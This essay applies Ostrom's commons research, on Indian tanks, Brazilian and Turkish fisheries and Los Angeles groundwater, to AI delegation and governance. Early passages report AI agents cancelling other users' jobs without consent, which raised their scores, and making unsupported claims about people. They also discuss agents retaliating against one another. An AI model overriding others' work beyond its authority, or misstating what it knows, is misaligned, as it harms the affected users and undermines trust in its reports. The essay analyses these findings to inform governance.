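A machine's promise could be more reliable than a person's. If eight principals gave their agents a fixed limit of 4.5 tokens on average, and nobody could change it until the game ended, the agents could not break their promises. People in the experiments mostly kept their promises without such a constraint. But an ordinary AI agent's promise depends on its principal's willingness to honour it, and the agent may not know what its principal would accept. In the personal-assistant setting, agents made claims about people that their information did not support in 58 per cent of Opus 5's team episodes and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5's, according to an AI judge. Nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones. Before relying on an agent's promise, the other side would need proof that the principal had authorised it.

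Reputation carries over less well to AI agents, since an operator can replace or rename an agent with a bad record. For scientific journals that publish work by AI agents, Törnberg suggests applying reciprocity to the operators instead. Operators would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions, with more credits needed for submissions that take more reviewing. Under such a rule at curl, people who send reports would be expected to help assess other people's. The rule might also lead to many careless reviews, and Törnberg accepts that somebody would have to review the reviews.

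Whether a reproach causes shame depends on who hears it. The insult in the laboratory worked because the culprit was in the room to hear it, even though nobody knew who the culprit was. If an agent receives the complaint, writes a polite reply and moves on, its principal may never feel any discomfort. A platform could forward complaints to the principal, but someone whose agent deals with hundreds of sites would probably stop reading them. A monthly count of broken agreements, shown to the principal's colleagues, might have more effect than the complaints.

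AI agents differ from people most in how they punish, because the effort that limits punishment by people is almost absent for software. In the shared-budget setting, Qwen agents and those running OpenAI's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did so. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so an operator who looks only at the total score might want more of it. The affected users would have good reason to object and to give their own agents the same powers.

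Retaliation that takes little effort could make feuds among agents much longer than those in human experiments. If each punishment provokes another with probability *r*, it leads on average to 1/(1 − *r*) punishments in all. Nikiforakis observed a rate of a quarter, which gives an average of 1.3 punishments. Agents that retaliate nine times in ten would average 10, and they could carry out all ten before their owners noticed. Limiting how often an agent may punish, or requiring a person to approve each penalty, would slow retaliation. The laboratory groups that chose their own fines did something similar by fixing the amount in advance.

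### When AI writes the messages

People may also make their own decisions and use AI only to write to one another. AI can do well some of what players do by talking in the common-pool game. It can calculate that 36 tokens is the best total, translate for players who share no language, and remind them what they agreed. Since the effect of a single conversation fades, an easy way to keep people talking could be valuable.

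AI also changes how people judge each other. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had people chat in pairs, some with AI-suggested replies. Participants rated partners as less cooperative when they suspected them of using the suggestions, but people who actually used more suggestions came across as more cooperative. In Röttger and colleagues' study of writing assistance, readers likewise sent slightly more money to authors who had used AI without saying so.

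That improvement is a problem for reciprocity if it reaches reliable and unreliable people alike. Suppose half the players in a group are reliable. Without AI, 80 per cent of reliable players and 40 per cent of unreliable ones write a warm, specific promise. Someone who writes one is then reliable with a probability of

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4),

or about 67 per cent. If AI lets everyone write such a promise, the probability falls back to 50 per cent. Each message looks more trustworthy, but the group has lost its means of telling whom to trust. A player who cooperates only with people who seem reliable would have to wait and see how they behave, and by then the resource may have suffered.

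Writing a promise may also affect the person who makes it. Somebody who tells seven others "I'll put in four" has had to think about the number and can expect to feel embarrassed about breaking the promise, whereas somebody who approved an AI-drafted paragraph without reading it closely may not remember agreeing. The weak effect of announcing numbers suggests that other parts of the conversation matter, but it doesn't show which ones. An AI draft would probably replace the "scumbucket" insult with a mild remark that the total was above the agreed level, which might shame the offender less but also provoke less revenge.

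Researchers could use the common-pool game to separate these effects. Some groups of players with 25 tokens would write their own messages, others would receive AI drafts, and a third set would have an AI system that only does the arithmetic. After ten rounds, the researchers would stop all communication and see which groups kept their promises longest. If the groups with AI drafts agreed sooner but also cheated sooner after communication stopped, the drafts would have replaced the part of the conversation that builds commitment. If those groups kept their promises as long as the others, the worry about AI-written promises would be mostly misplaced, at least among people who are affected by the outcome.

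## When new technology broke old commons institutions

People who keep their agreements can still lose a shared resource when someone arrives with better equipment. In their 2010 review, Cox and colleagues allowed one community to count as two cases, because some communities had managed a resource well for a long time and then struggled with something new, such as a market for timber. Ostrom also warned that sudden change can come too fast for users to adapt.

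### Private wells and shared tanks

A tank in South India is a reservoir that collects monsoon rain for the fields below it. In Tamil Nadu, informal groups of farmers shared the water and maintained the tanks and channels. A tank holds water only in the rainy season, while a well with a pump can supply its owner all year unless it runs dry. Palanisami writes in *Sustainable Management of Tank Irrigation Systems in India* that wells were supposed to protect farmers when tanks ran low late in the season, but became a major threat.

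According to IISD (2012), a research institute, the share of the state's irrigated area served by private wells and pumps rose from 26 per cent in 1960 to 54 per cent in 2005. The farmers' groups seem to have worked fairly well until the early 1970s. They then began to fail, and the decline sped up from the mid-1990s. The area irrigated by tanks fell from 936,000 hectares in 1960–61 to 410,000 in 2020–21.

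*Effects on poverty and equity of the decline in collective tank irrigation* (Kajisa, Palanisami and Sakurai, 2007) found, using village and household data from 1999, that the spread of private wells was a major reason collective management declined. *Institutional Landscapes in Common Pool Resource Management* likewise finds that more wells meant much less collective work on the tanks. A well owner has less reason to help with tank repairs, so a well can do this harm even if it takes no water from the tank.

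Suppose 50 farmers share a tank that costs 500 a year to maintain. The tank is worth 25 a year to a farmer without a well and 5 to a farmer with one, who still benefits because water seeping from the tank helps refill wells. The farmers who pay split the cost equally, and each farmer pays as long as the share is no more than the tank is worth to them. If all 50 pay, each share is 10. A farmer who gets a well stops paying, which raises the share for those who still pay.

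| Farmers still paying | Share of the cost | Worth to each of them | Worth to all 50 farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 25 | 850 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 25 | 650 |
| 19 | 26.3 | 25 | 630 |
| 12 | 41.7 | 25 | 490 |

Once 31 farmers have wells, the other 19 would each have to pay more than the tank is worth to them, so they stop paying too. The village then loses a tank that is worth 630 and costs 500 to maintain. Charging each well owner 4 would have saved the tank, because the other 19 farmers would then have paid 19.8 each.

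The farmers who could afford a well gained, while the poorer ones were left with a deteriorating tank. The well owners also had a new commons problem, because any of them could pump as much groundwater as they liked. Kajisa (2012) calls the replacement of tanks by wells a "double tragedy".

The state made it cheaper to leave the shared system. Lindberg, Rajagopal and colleagues did fieldwork in two districts in 1980 and 2005. They blame unregulated bore wells and free electricity, which mostly helped rich farmers. They also think water users' interests differed too much to give them much basis for acting together.

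Wells were partly a symptom of the tanks' decline and partly a cause. *Institutional Landscapes in Common Pool Resource Management* lists wells among the ways people coped with failing tanks, and Palanisami blames the decline on weak property rights, encroachment and government takeovers. A farmer whose tank was already silting up had a good reason to drill a well, and it is hard to tell from a single year's data which came first.

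### Nylon nets at Valença

Brazilian law opened the estuary at Valença, a port in Bahia, to every registered boat, but the canoe fishers had their own rules. Cordell and McKean report in *Making the Commons Work* that the fishers divided the northern part of the fishery into 258 named spots for casting nets, and each spot further by tide and phase of the moon. Their most valued method used the *calão*, a large encircling net that takes a crew of eight.

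A captain who wanted to fish outside the usual rights announced it in a bar several days ahead. The day before, he anchored a canoe at the spot with its paddles in the air, according to SES Library's *Valenca Canoe Fishery* (2022). Retired captains and fishermen's widows settled quarrels. If someone kept breaking the rules, other captains might refuse to recognise his fishing rights, sabotage his equipment or set his canoe adrift, according to Cordell's *Marginalidade Social e Apropriação Territorial Marítima na Bahia*.

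None of these rules capped the number of fishers, but the difficulty of the work kept it down, because an apprentice could take 10 to 15 years to learn the tides and the nets, and older captains chose whom to teach. If each captain trained one successor at a time and nobody retired, the number of captains would take at least ten years to double.

The national fisheries agency then introduced nylon nets, which were stronger than cotton ones. It hoped to help the canoe fishers, but they couldn't afford the nets. People with money could now enter fishing without the apprenticeship. SES Library lists four buyers who had never worked in fishing: a cloth merchant, two estate owners and the foreman of a textile factory. The new owners hired townspeople, some with little or no experience, at very low fixed wages.

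The local punishments also became much less effective. A *calão* typically cost a captain his life savings, so he had a strong reason to avoid a fight that might tear it. The owners of the nylon nets could afford to lose a few. Their hired crews had no stake in the exchange of favours that held the canoe fishers together, and the law was on their side.

Many canoe fishers gave up their nets for lines and fixed traps, and some moved into the mangrove swamps to gather shellfish. The traditional nets had made a slight comeback since 1976. How long the breakdown took is unclear, because SES Library dates the nylon nets to the 1950s in its 2022 account and to 1960 in its 2016 summary, and Cordell describes open competition by 1970.

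Accounts also differ on what happened to the fish stocks. FEE says that people overharvested the fishery and abandoned it, which does not fit the return of the old nets. SES Library concludes that the new nets did not necessarily harm the stocks. Cordell and McKean say that people had overfished some species and areas since 1970, but admit that they lack figures on costs and catches. SES Library's case covers 1970 and 1971, while Cordell and McKean draw on a survey from 1982 and 1983, so both could be right about their own period. The harm to the canoe fishers' income and standing is much better established than the harm to the fish.

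### Trawlers on the Turkish coast

At Taşucu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, better boats at first strengthened the commons. In another chapter of *Making the Commons Work*, Fikret Berkes reports that the port had two motorised fishing boats and five rowboats in 1968, and that most others who fished for a living used dynamite. A new cooperative banned dynamite and helped its members buy proper equipment. By 1971 they owned 40 motorised boats. They had also used shotguns to chase trawlers out of the bay. National rules at the time required trawlers to stay three miles from the coast.

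In 1983 trawler owners got permits to catch shrimp in the bay for part of the year. The cooperative fought the exemption and lost. Its members' total catch fell from 34.3 tonnes in 1983 to 22.8 tonnes in 1987. Berkes also followed six experienced fishers. Their average annual catch per trip fell only from 17.5 to 16.6 kilograms, which could be chance. But their average for January to May fell from 20.5 to 6.2 kilograms. Since the trawlers came for only part of the year, the annual figure may hide much of their effect.

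Losing the fish then divided the fishers. Some members sold to outside buyers to get a higher price for their smaller catch, and the cooperative began expelling them in 1987. But it could not stop them from fishing, so it lost control of the local market as well as the bay. The members had spent 15 years building the cooperative, and four years after the exemption it could no longer act as a group.

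At Bodrum, farther west, the government encouraged owners to build trawlers in the 1970s and rarely enforced the three-mile limit. Early profits attracted more boats until the fleet cost more to run than it earned. A local cooperative tried to mediate between the trawler operators and the small-boat fishers, but it was inactive by 1983. Stricter rules eventually drove most of the trawlers to shrimp grounds near Mersin, on Taşucu's stretch of coast. But the small-boat fishers were no better off, because tourism had raised the price of fish and brought in part-timers and charter boats.

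A third Turkish port, Alanya, had no trouble with trawlers because the sea is in places 1,000 metres deep only a kilometre from shore. Its fishers draw lots for 34 spots each September and move along one spot a day, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. Ostrom admired this system but classed it as fragile, partly because it does not limit how many people may fish. Like Valença's apprenticeship, the steep seabed is a limit nobody had to enforce, and a new kind of boat or net could remove it.

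### Two fisheries that kept their rules

Fishers in the harbour of Port Lameron, Nova Scotia, faced a test much like Valença's. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes 99 fishers there, nearly all descended from nineteenth-century settlers, who had divided their waters into zones for different kinds of gear. In 1975 four captains used large federal subsidies to buy a type of gill net that got in the way of the other boats. Their neighbours objected, and by 1980 all four had got rid of the nets.

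In both places, public money helped four buyers bring in a disruptive net. But the buyers at Port Lameron were fishers from the same harbour, who had to keep living and working beside the people they were annoying. Two cases can't prove that this explains the different outcomes, and the nets at Port Lameron may also have been less profitable. Port Lameron's fishers could also put pressure on fishers from neighbouring harbours. When a fisher from the next harbour set his lines across a local man's, the local man complained over citizens band radio, others listening supported him, and the offender apologised.

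Maine's lobster fishery is the best-known case of a commons that survived new technology. Its fishers adopted engines, then hydraulic haulers and wire traps. The anthropologist James Acheson, who began writing about the fishery in the early 1970s, found that each harbour's fishers defended their own territory. They might first warn an intruder by tying a knot on his buoys, and later cut his trap lines. Maine's urchin divers had no such territories, and their fishery collapsed.

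The type of gear probably mattered as much as the territories. Maine bans trawling for lobsters, so a faster boat lets a fisher reach more traps but doesn't change how a trap works. The lobsters come up alive, so the fisher can throw back those the law protects, including small lobsters, very large ones and females carrying eggs. A fisher using a trawl or a nylon net has much less chance to correct a mistake.

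Maine did not adapt smoothly, though. Lobster catches were very low between the world wars, after engines had spread, and the state added the upper size limit only in 1933. Faster boats blurred the borders between harbours, and Maine had no statewide limit on traps until the 1990s. Catches rose from about 20 million pounds a year in the 1980s to more than 130 million in 2016, but warmer water and the loss of cod, which eat young lobsters, probably explain much of the increase.

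### Markets, population and the state

Cordell and McKean conclude from the Valença case that "technical innovation per se is not destructive". Taşucu's first 15 years support that conclusion, since engines helped the cooperative grow. In every case, other changes arrived at the same time as the technology, and some could have done the damage alone.

The strongest rival explanation for the breakdown of the fisheries' institutions is growing demand. New roads connected southern Bahia to the cities of southern Brazil, and tourists raised prices at Bodrum. Without buyers, fishers would have had little reason to catch more with nylon nets. But they could only sell what their equipment let them catch, so demand and equipment probably each made the other more harmful.

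Population growth explains these breakdowns less well than new technology does. It did put more pressure on Tamil Nadu's tanks, but at Valença the trouble came from a few investors and their hired crews. At Taşucu, the number of cooperative members who landed at least 200 kilograms a year fell from 45 to 39 between 1983 and 1987, so an increase in local fishers cannot explain the decline.

State policy contributed to all three failures. Tamil Nadu gave away electricity for pumps, and Turkey exempted the trawlers from its own rule. Brazil let investors claim tax relief on 25 to 75 per cent of the income they put into fishing. Brazil's catch nearly tripled, from 280,000 tons in 1960 to 816,000 in 1974, then levelled off. A government can also break a commons without new technology. After Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers who felt they had lost control of them began to cut too many trees.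 In 1978 the government started handing forest land back, and Ostrom reports encouraging results.

Different policies might therefore have saved the cooperative at Taşucu and perhaps the canoe fishers' territories. Ostrom's *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* quotes a proposal to extend the boundary principle so that users must be "able to effectively defend the resource from outsiders", and neither group could do this once the state sided with the newcomers. The tanks would have been harder to save. Even if farmers had paid the full price for electricity, many would have preferred a private supply that lasted all year, and the shared system would have lost some of the people who maintained it.

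### Wells, nets and AI agents

Stack Overflow most resembles the tanks. A programmer who asks an AI model no longer needs the site, much as a farmer with a well no longer needs the tank. Both still benefit from the resource they stopped using, because the tank's water seeps into the well and the model learned from the site's old answers.

The comparison fails on how leaving affects the people who stay. When farmers leave, the tanks need as much repair as before, so each remaining farmer has to contribute more. Volunteers have less to do when people stop asking questions, so the people who left have no extra burden to compensate them for. People also left in a different order. Wells are expensive, so the richer farmers left the tanks first, whereas AI assistants are cheap and Stack Overflow lost basic questions fastest.

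Unlike a well, AI can also do some of the upkeep. In the tank example, if a machine cut the cost of repairs from 500 to 200, the tank would need only eight paying farmers instead of 20. But AI has to help with the work that too few people do, which on Korean Wikipedia was reviewing articles rather than writing them.

Curl lost the same sort of protection as Valença when AI made convincing reports easy to write. A community that loses such a difficulty needs an explicit limit to replace it. But the limit should not simply restore the old difficulty, because some of the AI-assisted reports to curl described real vulnerabilities, whereas the hired crews at Valença brought the estuary nothing.

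Local pressure works mainly on AI adopters who belong to the community. The captains at Port Lameron belonged to theirs, as did most users of Korean Wikipedia's translation tool, who were established editors. Most people who sent reports to curl were strangers. Anyone at Port Lameron could also see what gear a boat was using, but most AI-written text carries no visible mark, so a rule that bans or limits AI is much harder to enforce than a rule about nets.

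Communities that decide to close their boundaries should also expect a rush to get in. When Canada began licensing fishers, people who were not fishing took out licences in case the government later limited the number. Ostrom cites figures showing that registered fishers in Newfoundland rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although only an estimated 11,197 people were fishing. A website that announced a coming freeze on new accounts would prompt the same response, and software can open accounts far faster than people can apply for licences. The site would do better to give places to people who had contributed before the announcement, then admit newcomers gradually.

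## Whether many centres of governance can cope with global scale and speed

A website's operator can freeze accounts on that site but can't govern the AI systems people use across the internet, and no world authority exists to do so. Polycentric governance is an arrangement between these two, in which many decision centres are formally independent but take one another into account.

The idea of many centres of governance comes from a dispute about American cities. Critics complained that dozens of overlapping cities, counties and special districts produced "organized chaos", and wanted to merge them into one large government. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Tiebout and Warren (1961) defended the existing arrangement and called the proposed single government "Gargantua". In their account, independent centres form a working system only if they compete, make contracts with each other or take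 their disputes to a shared authority such as a court. Researchers have to check in each case whether they do.

Ostrom and colleagues also saw where many centres of governance would struggle. Neighbouring towns readily agree to share fire engines because a large fire could strike any of them. But when towns have to pay to clean up a nuisance, each can excuse its inaction by blaming the others.

### The water under Los Angeles

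For her doctorate, Elinor Ostrom studied West Basin, a body of groundwater beneath coastal Los Angeles. In 1945 roughly 310 users pumped from it, including ten oil companies, seven cities and many farmers. They took more than 75,000 acre-feet that year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), and sea water seeped in to replace almost 47,000 acre-feet of it. Grass died on school lawns watered from the wells. Users had a reason to pump faster, because a long record of pumping would strengthen their legal claim to the water.

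Several bodies shared the work of saving the basin. The users formed an association to discuss the problem, and a court limited how much each could pump. One new public district bought imported water, and another taxed pumping to pay for refilling the basin. A line of wells injected fresh water to keep seawater out.

Blomquist (1992), in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, found that all seven managed basins he evaluated had stopped the depletion. Compliance was so high that no user had ever received a penalty, even after almost 50 years in the oldest case. But many small pumpers had left, partly because of the court cases and partly because the cities were growing. Most basins under court settlements also solved part of their problem by importing water from rivers elsewhere, according to California WaterBlog's *Evaluating California's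 adjudicated groundwater basins in the SGMA era* (2016).

The courts were essential. In 1935 Pasadena asked everyone who pumped from nearby Raymond Basin to cut back voluntarily, but the effort failed and the city sued two years later, according to *History of The Raymond Basin Adjudication*. The dates in the table come from *History and Role of Groundwater Adjudications in Southern California* (Blomquist, 2016).

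| Basin | Suit filed | First judgment | End of the case | Years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 1937 | 1944 | 1949 | 12 |
| West | 1945 | 1961 | 1964 | 19 |
| San Fernando Valley | 1955 | 1968 | 1979 | 24 |
| Central | 1962 | 1965 | 1966 | 4 |
| Mojave, first attempt | 1966 | None | Abandoned in 1975 | 9 |
| Main San Gabriel | 1968 | 1973 | 1973 | 5 |
| Chino | 1975 | 1978 | 1978 | 3 |
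| Mojave, second attempt | 1990 | 1996 | 2002 | 12 |

West Basin's users had been pumping more than the yearly supply since the 1930s, so about three decades passed before they settled. Cases generally got shorter as users borrowed solutions from other basins. Good information also helped. Raymond Basin's users reached an agreement the same year a court-appointed expert reported on the water supply. But in the San Fernando Valley, its expert reported in 1962 and the parties fought for another 17 years.

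The first Mojave case shows the risk of hurrying. Blomquist concluded that most failures in these basins came from imposing a ready-made formula or from acting before users agreed on how serious the problem was.

### From a basin to the planet

California's groundwater pumpers shared one state, one legal system and a resource with physical boundaries. *Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) lists six ways in which global resources such as the climate differ from local ones. The last column of the table extends the comparison to AI delegation.

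| | Local commons | Global commons | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A forest or a watershed | The planet | Mixed. People everywhere use the same few models, but much of the damage falls on one website, language edition or profession. |
| Number of users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions | More than a billion, although a handful of developers decide how most of the systems behave. |
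| Awareness of the damage | Users mean to take the fish or the wood. | Damage is a side effect of something else, such as driving. | Mostly a side effect. Nobody asks a model a question in order to shrink a public archive. |
| Who bears the cost | Mainly the users themselves | Often people on other continents or in later generations | Mixed. Programmers may miss the answers they no longer post, but curl's volunteers bear the cost of strangers' reports. |
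| Culture and institutions | Similar | Varied | Varied overall, but similar within a profession or an established site. |
| Learning from experience | Feasible, because the resource recovers within a generation and behaves fairly predictably | Limited, because there is one planet and some damage is permanent | Better than for the climate, because many sites can try different rules. But a new model can make last year's lesson useless. |

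The damage from AI delegation is often local, even though its causes are global. Small governing bodies can therefore do more about it than they can about climate change. A software project that limits submissions protects its own reviewers even if no other project does the same, whereas a city that cuts its emissions barely affects its own climate.

Stern then assessed Ostrom's principles and reached the same verdicts for global resources and for the risks of new technologies. He rejected one, doubted another and thought the other six could be applied, but with difficulty. He also added four of his own.

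| Principle | Stern's verdict | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No. Everyone is inside. | Partly. A site can list its members, but the open web cannot. |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly. The planet's conditions are too varied to specify, though long-term carbon budgets would suit a gas that lingers. | Yes for one site, which can match its limits to its reviewers' hours. Doubtful for trust in general. |
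| Collective choice | Yes, if it brings in everyone with a stake and not only the users. | Yes, with difficulty. The volunteers and future trainees who may lose most are often not the AI companies' customers. |
| Accountable monitors | Yes, but they must be independent of the largest users, who hold the data and have reasons to under-report. | Yes, for the same reason. AI companies hold the records of private conversations. |
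| Graduated sanctions | Yes, but the parties live under different legal systems. | Yes, where an account leads back to an owner with something to lose. |
| Conflict resolution | Yes, but some of the parties may not have been born yet. | Easy within one site, hard between a volunteer and a foreign company. |
| Right to organise | Yes, but permission is not enough. Local groups also need knowledge and money. | Yes. Volunteers need access to data, and competing firms need to know which agreements are legal. |
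| Nested layers | Yes, but higher layers must stop lower ones from pushing costs onto others. | Yes. A site can't identify the owners of agents by itself. |
| *Added:* invest in science | Yes. Users often know too little about the resource. | Yes. Nobody has a good measure of how fast public knowledge or expertise is declining. |
| *Added:* combine science with public deliberation | Yes. Each party reads uncertain results in its own favour. | Yes. Developers and volunteers can read the same fall in public questions as progress or as loss. |
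| *Added:* plan for rules to change | Yes. | Yes, and more urgently, because the technology changes within months. |
| *Added:* use several kinds of institution | Yes. Treaties and regulation are not the only tools. | Yes. Sites, professional bodies, insurers and courts can each reach different people. |

### How long rules take

Scale and speed are separate problems, since a treaty that covers the whole world can still arrive too late, and a single website can change its rules overnight. An institution has to notice a problem, agree on a response, act on it and revise it when circumstances change. Noticing alone can take about five years if the problem is a slow decline measured once a year.

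The table compares four government measures with two community rules.

| Rule | First step | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal in April 2021 | August 2024, with duties applying in stages | 39 months |
| California's SB 53 | An earlier bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill in March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
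| Manchester Compact | British proposal in November 2026 | Not yet agreed | – |
| Korean Wikipedia's daily limit on AI translation | Release of the tool in spring 2025 | February 2026 | About 10 months |
| End of curl's bounty | Its founder's public complaint in July 2025 | January 2026 | About 6 months |

Suppose the load on a group of reviewers doubles every year, roughly as it did at curl. A rule that takes six months to make arrives when the load is 1.4 times its original size, and one that takes 39 months arrives when the load is 9.5 times the original.

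AI's abilities have grown faster still. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown almost fiftyfold while the EU was passing its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed 19 months before ChatGPT was released. However, O'Neill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the trend holds for real-world tasks.

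*The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, adds that the Act will be hard to amend. California's water users handled a similar difficulty by separating slow decisions from quick ones. The Main San Gabriel case took five years, but the judgment let a nine-member board set the total amount of pumping every year. The courts also kept the right to revisit their judgments, and WRD's *West Coast Basin Amended Judgment* (2014) changed West Basin's rules 53 years after the original ruling. An AI law could likewise require operators to respect whatever numerical limits websites set.

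Temporary rules can also save time. West Basin's users had an interim agreement in 1955, six years before the judgment.

### What the current laws cover

A law that works quickly does little to protect public knowledge if it addresses a different problem. Under the RAISE Act, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 also requires published frameworks, allows 15 days for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Both laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. A forum that loses its contributors over five years would probably never trigger a report, because no single incident occurs.

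The EU AI Act covers somewhat more. Its transparency duties help protect trust, and it requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, which gives publishers some protection. But CFG points out that labour-market disruption and the concentration of power fall outside the Act's scope. None of the three laws makes anyone responsible for replacing experts as they retire.

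The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The disclosure rules could cover yearly figures on public knowledge or trust, but only if somebody asks for them during the negotiations.

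### What many centres do well

Separate bodies can try different rules at the same time. English Wikipedia restricted AI text while the Korean edition built a tool for producing it, and each can now learn from the other. Under a single worldwide policy, both would have had the same rule and no alternative to compare it with. Separate bodies also provide some protection when one of them fails. If a national law doesn't stop a flood of AI-written reports, a software project can still stop accepting reports for a month.

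The third advantage is local knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that oncologists, for example, learn how AI performs in cancer care by using it, so a central regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance. It suggests that licensing bodies, insurers and public purchasers could each set conditions. AI companies would then have to satisfy many authorities instead of winning over one regulator.

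This pressure works because hospitals and governments buy AI systems and can refuse to buy them. A volunteer project has no such leverage over a company that sells to other customers. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger for medicine than for public knowledge.

### Where many centres fall short

One danger is leakage, where a rule in one place moves the damage elsewhere. Suppose ten software projects each receive 100 weak submissions a week, and nine of them start accepting only 40 each. If senders redirect the rest to the tenth project, it receives 640 a week, but if they give up, it still receives 100. The redirected submissions may also go to the project with the fewest volunteers.

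Gaps can remain even when there are many rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. They warn that firms don't know which ones to follow and that multinational firms may shop around for the most convenient regulator. According to *Coordinating Technology Governance*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a new technology usually brings inconsistent recommendations and duplicated effort. Large firms can more easily afford lawyers to sort this out than small firms can.

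Local bodies are also open to capture. Cosmos Institute notes that the people who attend public design sessions are usually activists, academics and professionals rather than a random sample of those affected. Professional bodies also have their own interests. One reader of the essay commented that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Ostrom's fishers could not gain in this way for long, because managing the fishery badly reduced their own income.

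The concentration of AI development is harder to deal with. Cosmos Institute concedes that no number of professional bodies can change a few companies' control of the most powerful models. Garrido-Merchán points to publicly funded computing pools, such as Europe's EuroHPC initiative, as one way to widen access, but he also lists the shortage of computing power among the main limits on community-run AI.

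### Who may agree to slow down

A dispute in September 2026 tested how far Ostrom's seventh principle, the right to organise, should extend to companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow AI development together for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition are breaking antitrust law and reducing the value of what subscribers buy (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work did not need to wait for a waiver.

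Any agreement to take less from a commons can look like an agreement to sell less. If all the fishers in a bay halve their catch, they protect the stock but also raise the price of fish. Whether the public gains depends on what the agreement protects and who has a say in it. AI developers are not a community of volunteers, students and readers defending something they all depend on, and none of those groups took part in the exchange of 12 September. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer similarly criticised leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

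But competitors can legitimately agree under public supervision. In West Basin, oil and water companies promised to pump less, and a court examined and approved the terms. American law has long treated public programmes differently from private deals. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales, because the restraint came from the state. Amodei's waiver would have involved less supervision than West Basin had, since he did not think the government needed to take part in the talks. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. A safer route, then, is for companies to propose a limit in public and for a government body to hear from other people before adopting it.

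People who supply public knowledge could face the same legal risk. For example, news publishers that jointly set a price for crawlers might face a similar claim, even though each is far weaker than the AI company it bargains with.

A slowdown would give slow institutions more time, although it would not bring contributors back to Stack Overflow. If AI's abilities doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, they would grow about sevenfold during a 39-month legislative process instead of almost fiftyfold.

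### Whether AI can speed up governance

In West Basin, seven years passed between the lawsuit and the expert's first report. AI could probably shorten this kind of work by reading well records, spotting missing data and estimating total use. It is less clear that people would act sooner if they had the information sooner.

*Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) reports a randomised trial in 76 Indigenous communities, one of the six community monitoring trials. In 39 of the communities, monitors received automatic alerts of forest clearing, along with training and pay for going on patrol. The estimated saving was 8.4 hectares of forest per community in the first year and 3.3 in the second, but both figures are within the range of chance. The alerts had existed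 before the trial but had rarely reached villagers in time. People had to deliver them, walk to the site and confront whoever was cutting the trees.

AI has also done well at drafting agreements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups of British people write their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group, members criticised it, and the model revised it. More than 5,700 people took part. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a skilled professional might have done better.

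This could save weeks of drafting for a community that speaks several languages. But nobody in the experiment had to give anything up. West Basin's users were dividing valuable water, and agreeing on a fair summary of everyone's opinion would not have settled who should pump less. The participants also dealt with the model instead of talking to one another, so they had little chance to make the personal promises that held groups together in the common-pool game. AI seems most useful for the first step, noticing, and for the paperwork of the second. The Mojave case suggests that a community that skips the argument may still have to have it later.

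### Local limits above a common floor

American policing offers a useful model for dividing the work of governance, because the best scale differed from task to task. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied police services in 80 metropolitan areas. Police got the most out of their resources where many separate departments handled patrols and similar work, but only a few bodies ran radio communications and crime laboratories.

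Local bodies are best placed to set limits on AI delegation that depend on local conditions. A software project knows how many reports its volunteers can check, a language edition knows how many translations its editors can review, and a medical college knows which skills a doctor must keep. These bodies can act within months and correct their mistakes quickly.

Shared minimum rules are necessary where a community can't solve a problem inside its own boundaries. Sites need a way to trace an agent to its owner, and monitors need a legal right to audited figures from AI companies. Liability for harm to outsiders also has to come from law, because the threat of users leaving doesn't protect people who were never users. No local body could look after general trust, so it depends mostly on shared standards for provenance and on courts. Cosmos Institute adds to this list the security of the most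 powerful models and limits on dangerous capabilities, which no professional body could enforce.

Global rules should set minimum duties and let communities add stricter ones. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. For example, a law that gave every AI agent the right to use any open website would remove the limits on use that volunteers rely on.

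A common minimum standard does not require a treaty among all countries. A handful of companies run the most widely used AI systems, so similar rules in a few large markets could cover most AI use. They would not cover all of it, because anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, whose files are public, and remove its safeguards. Websites would still need their own limits on agents that run on such models.
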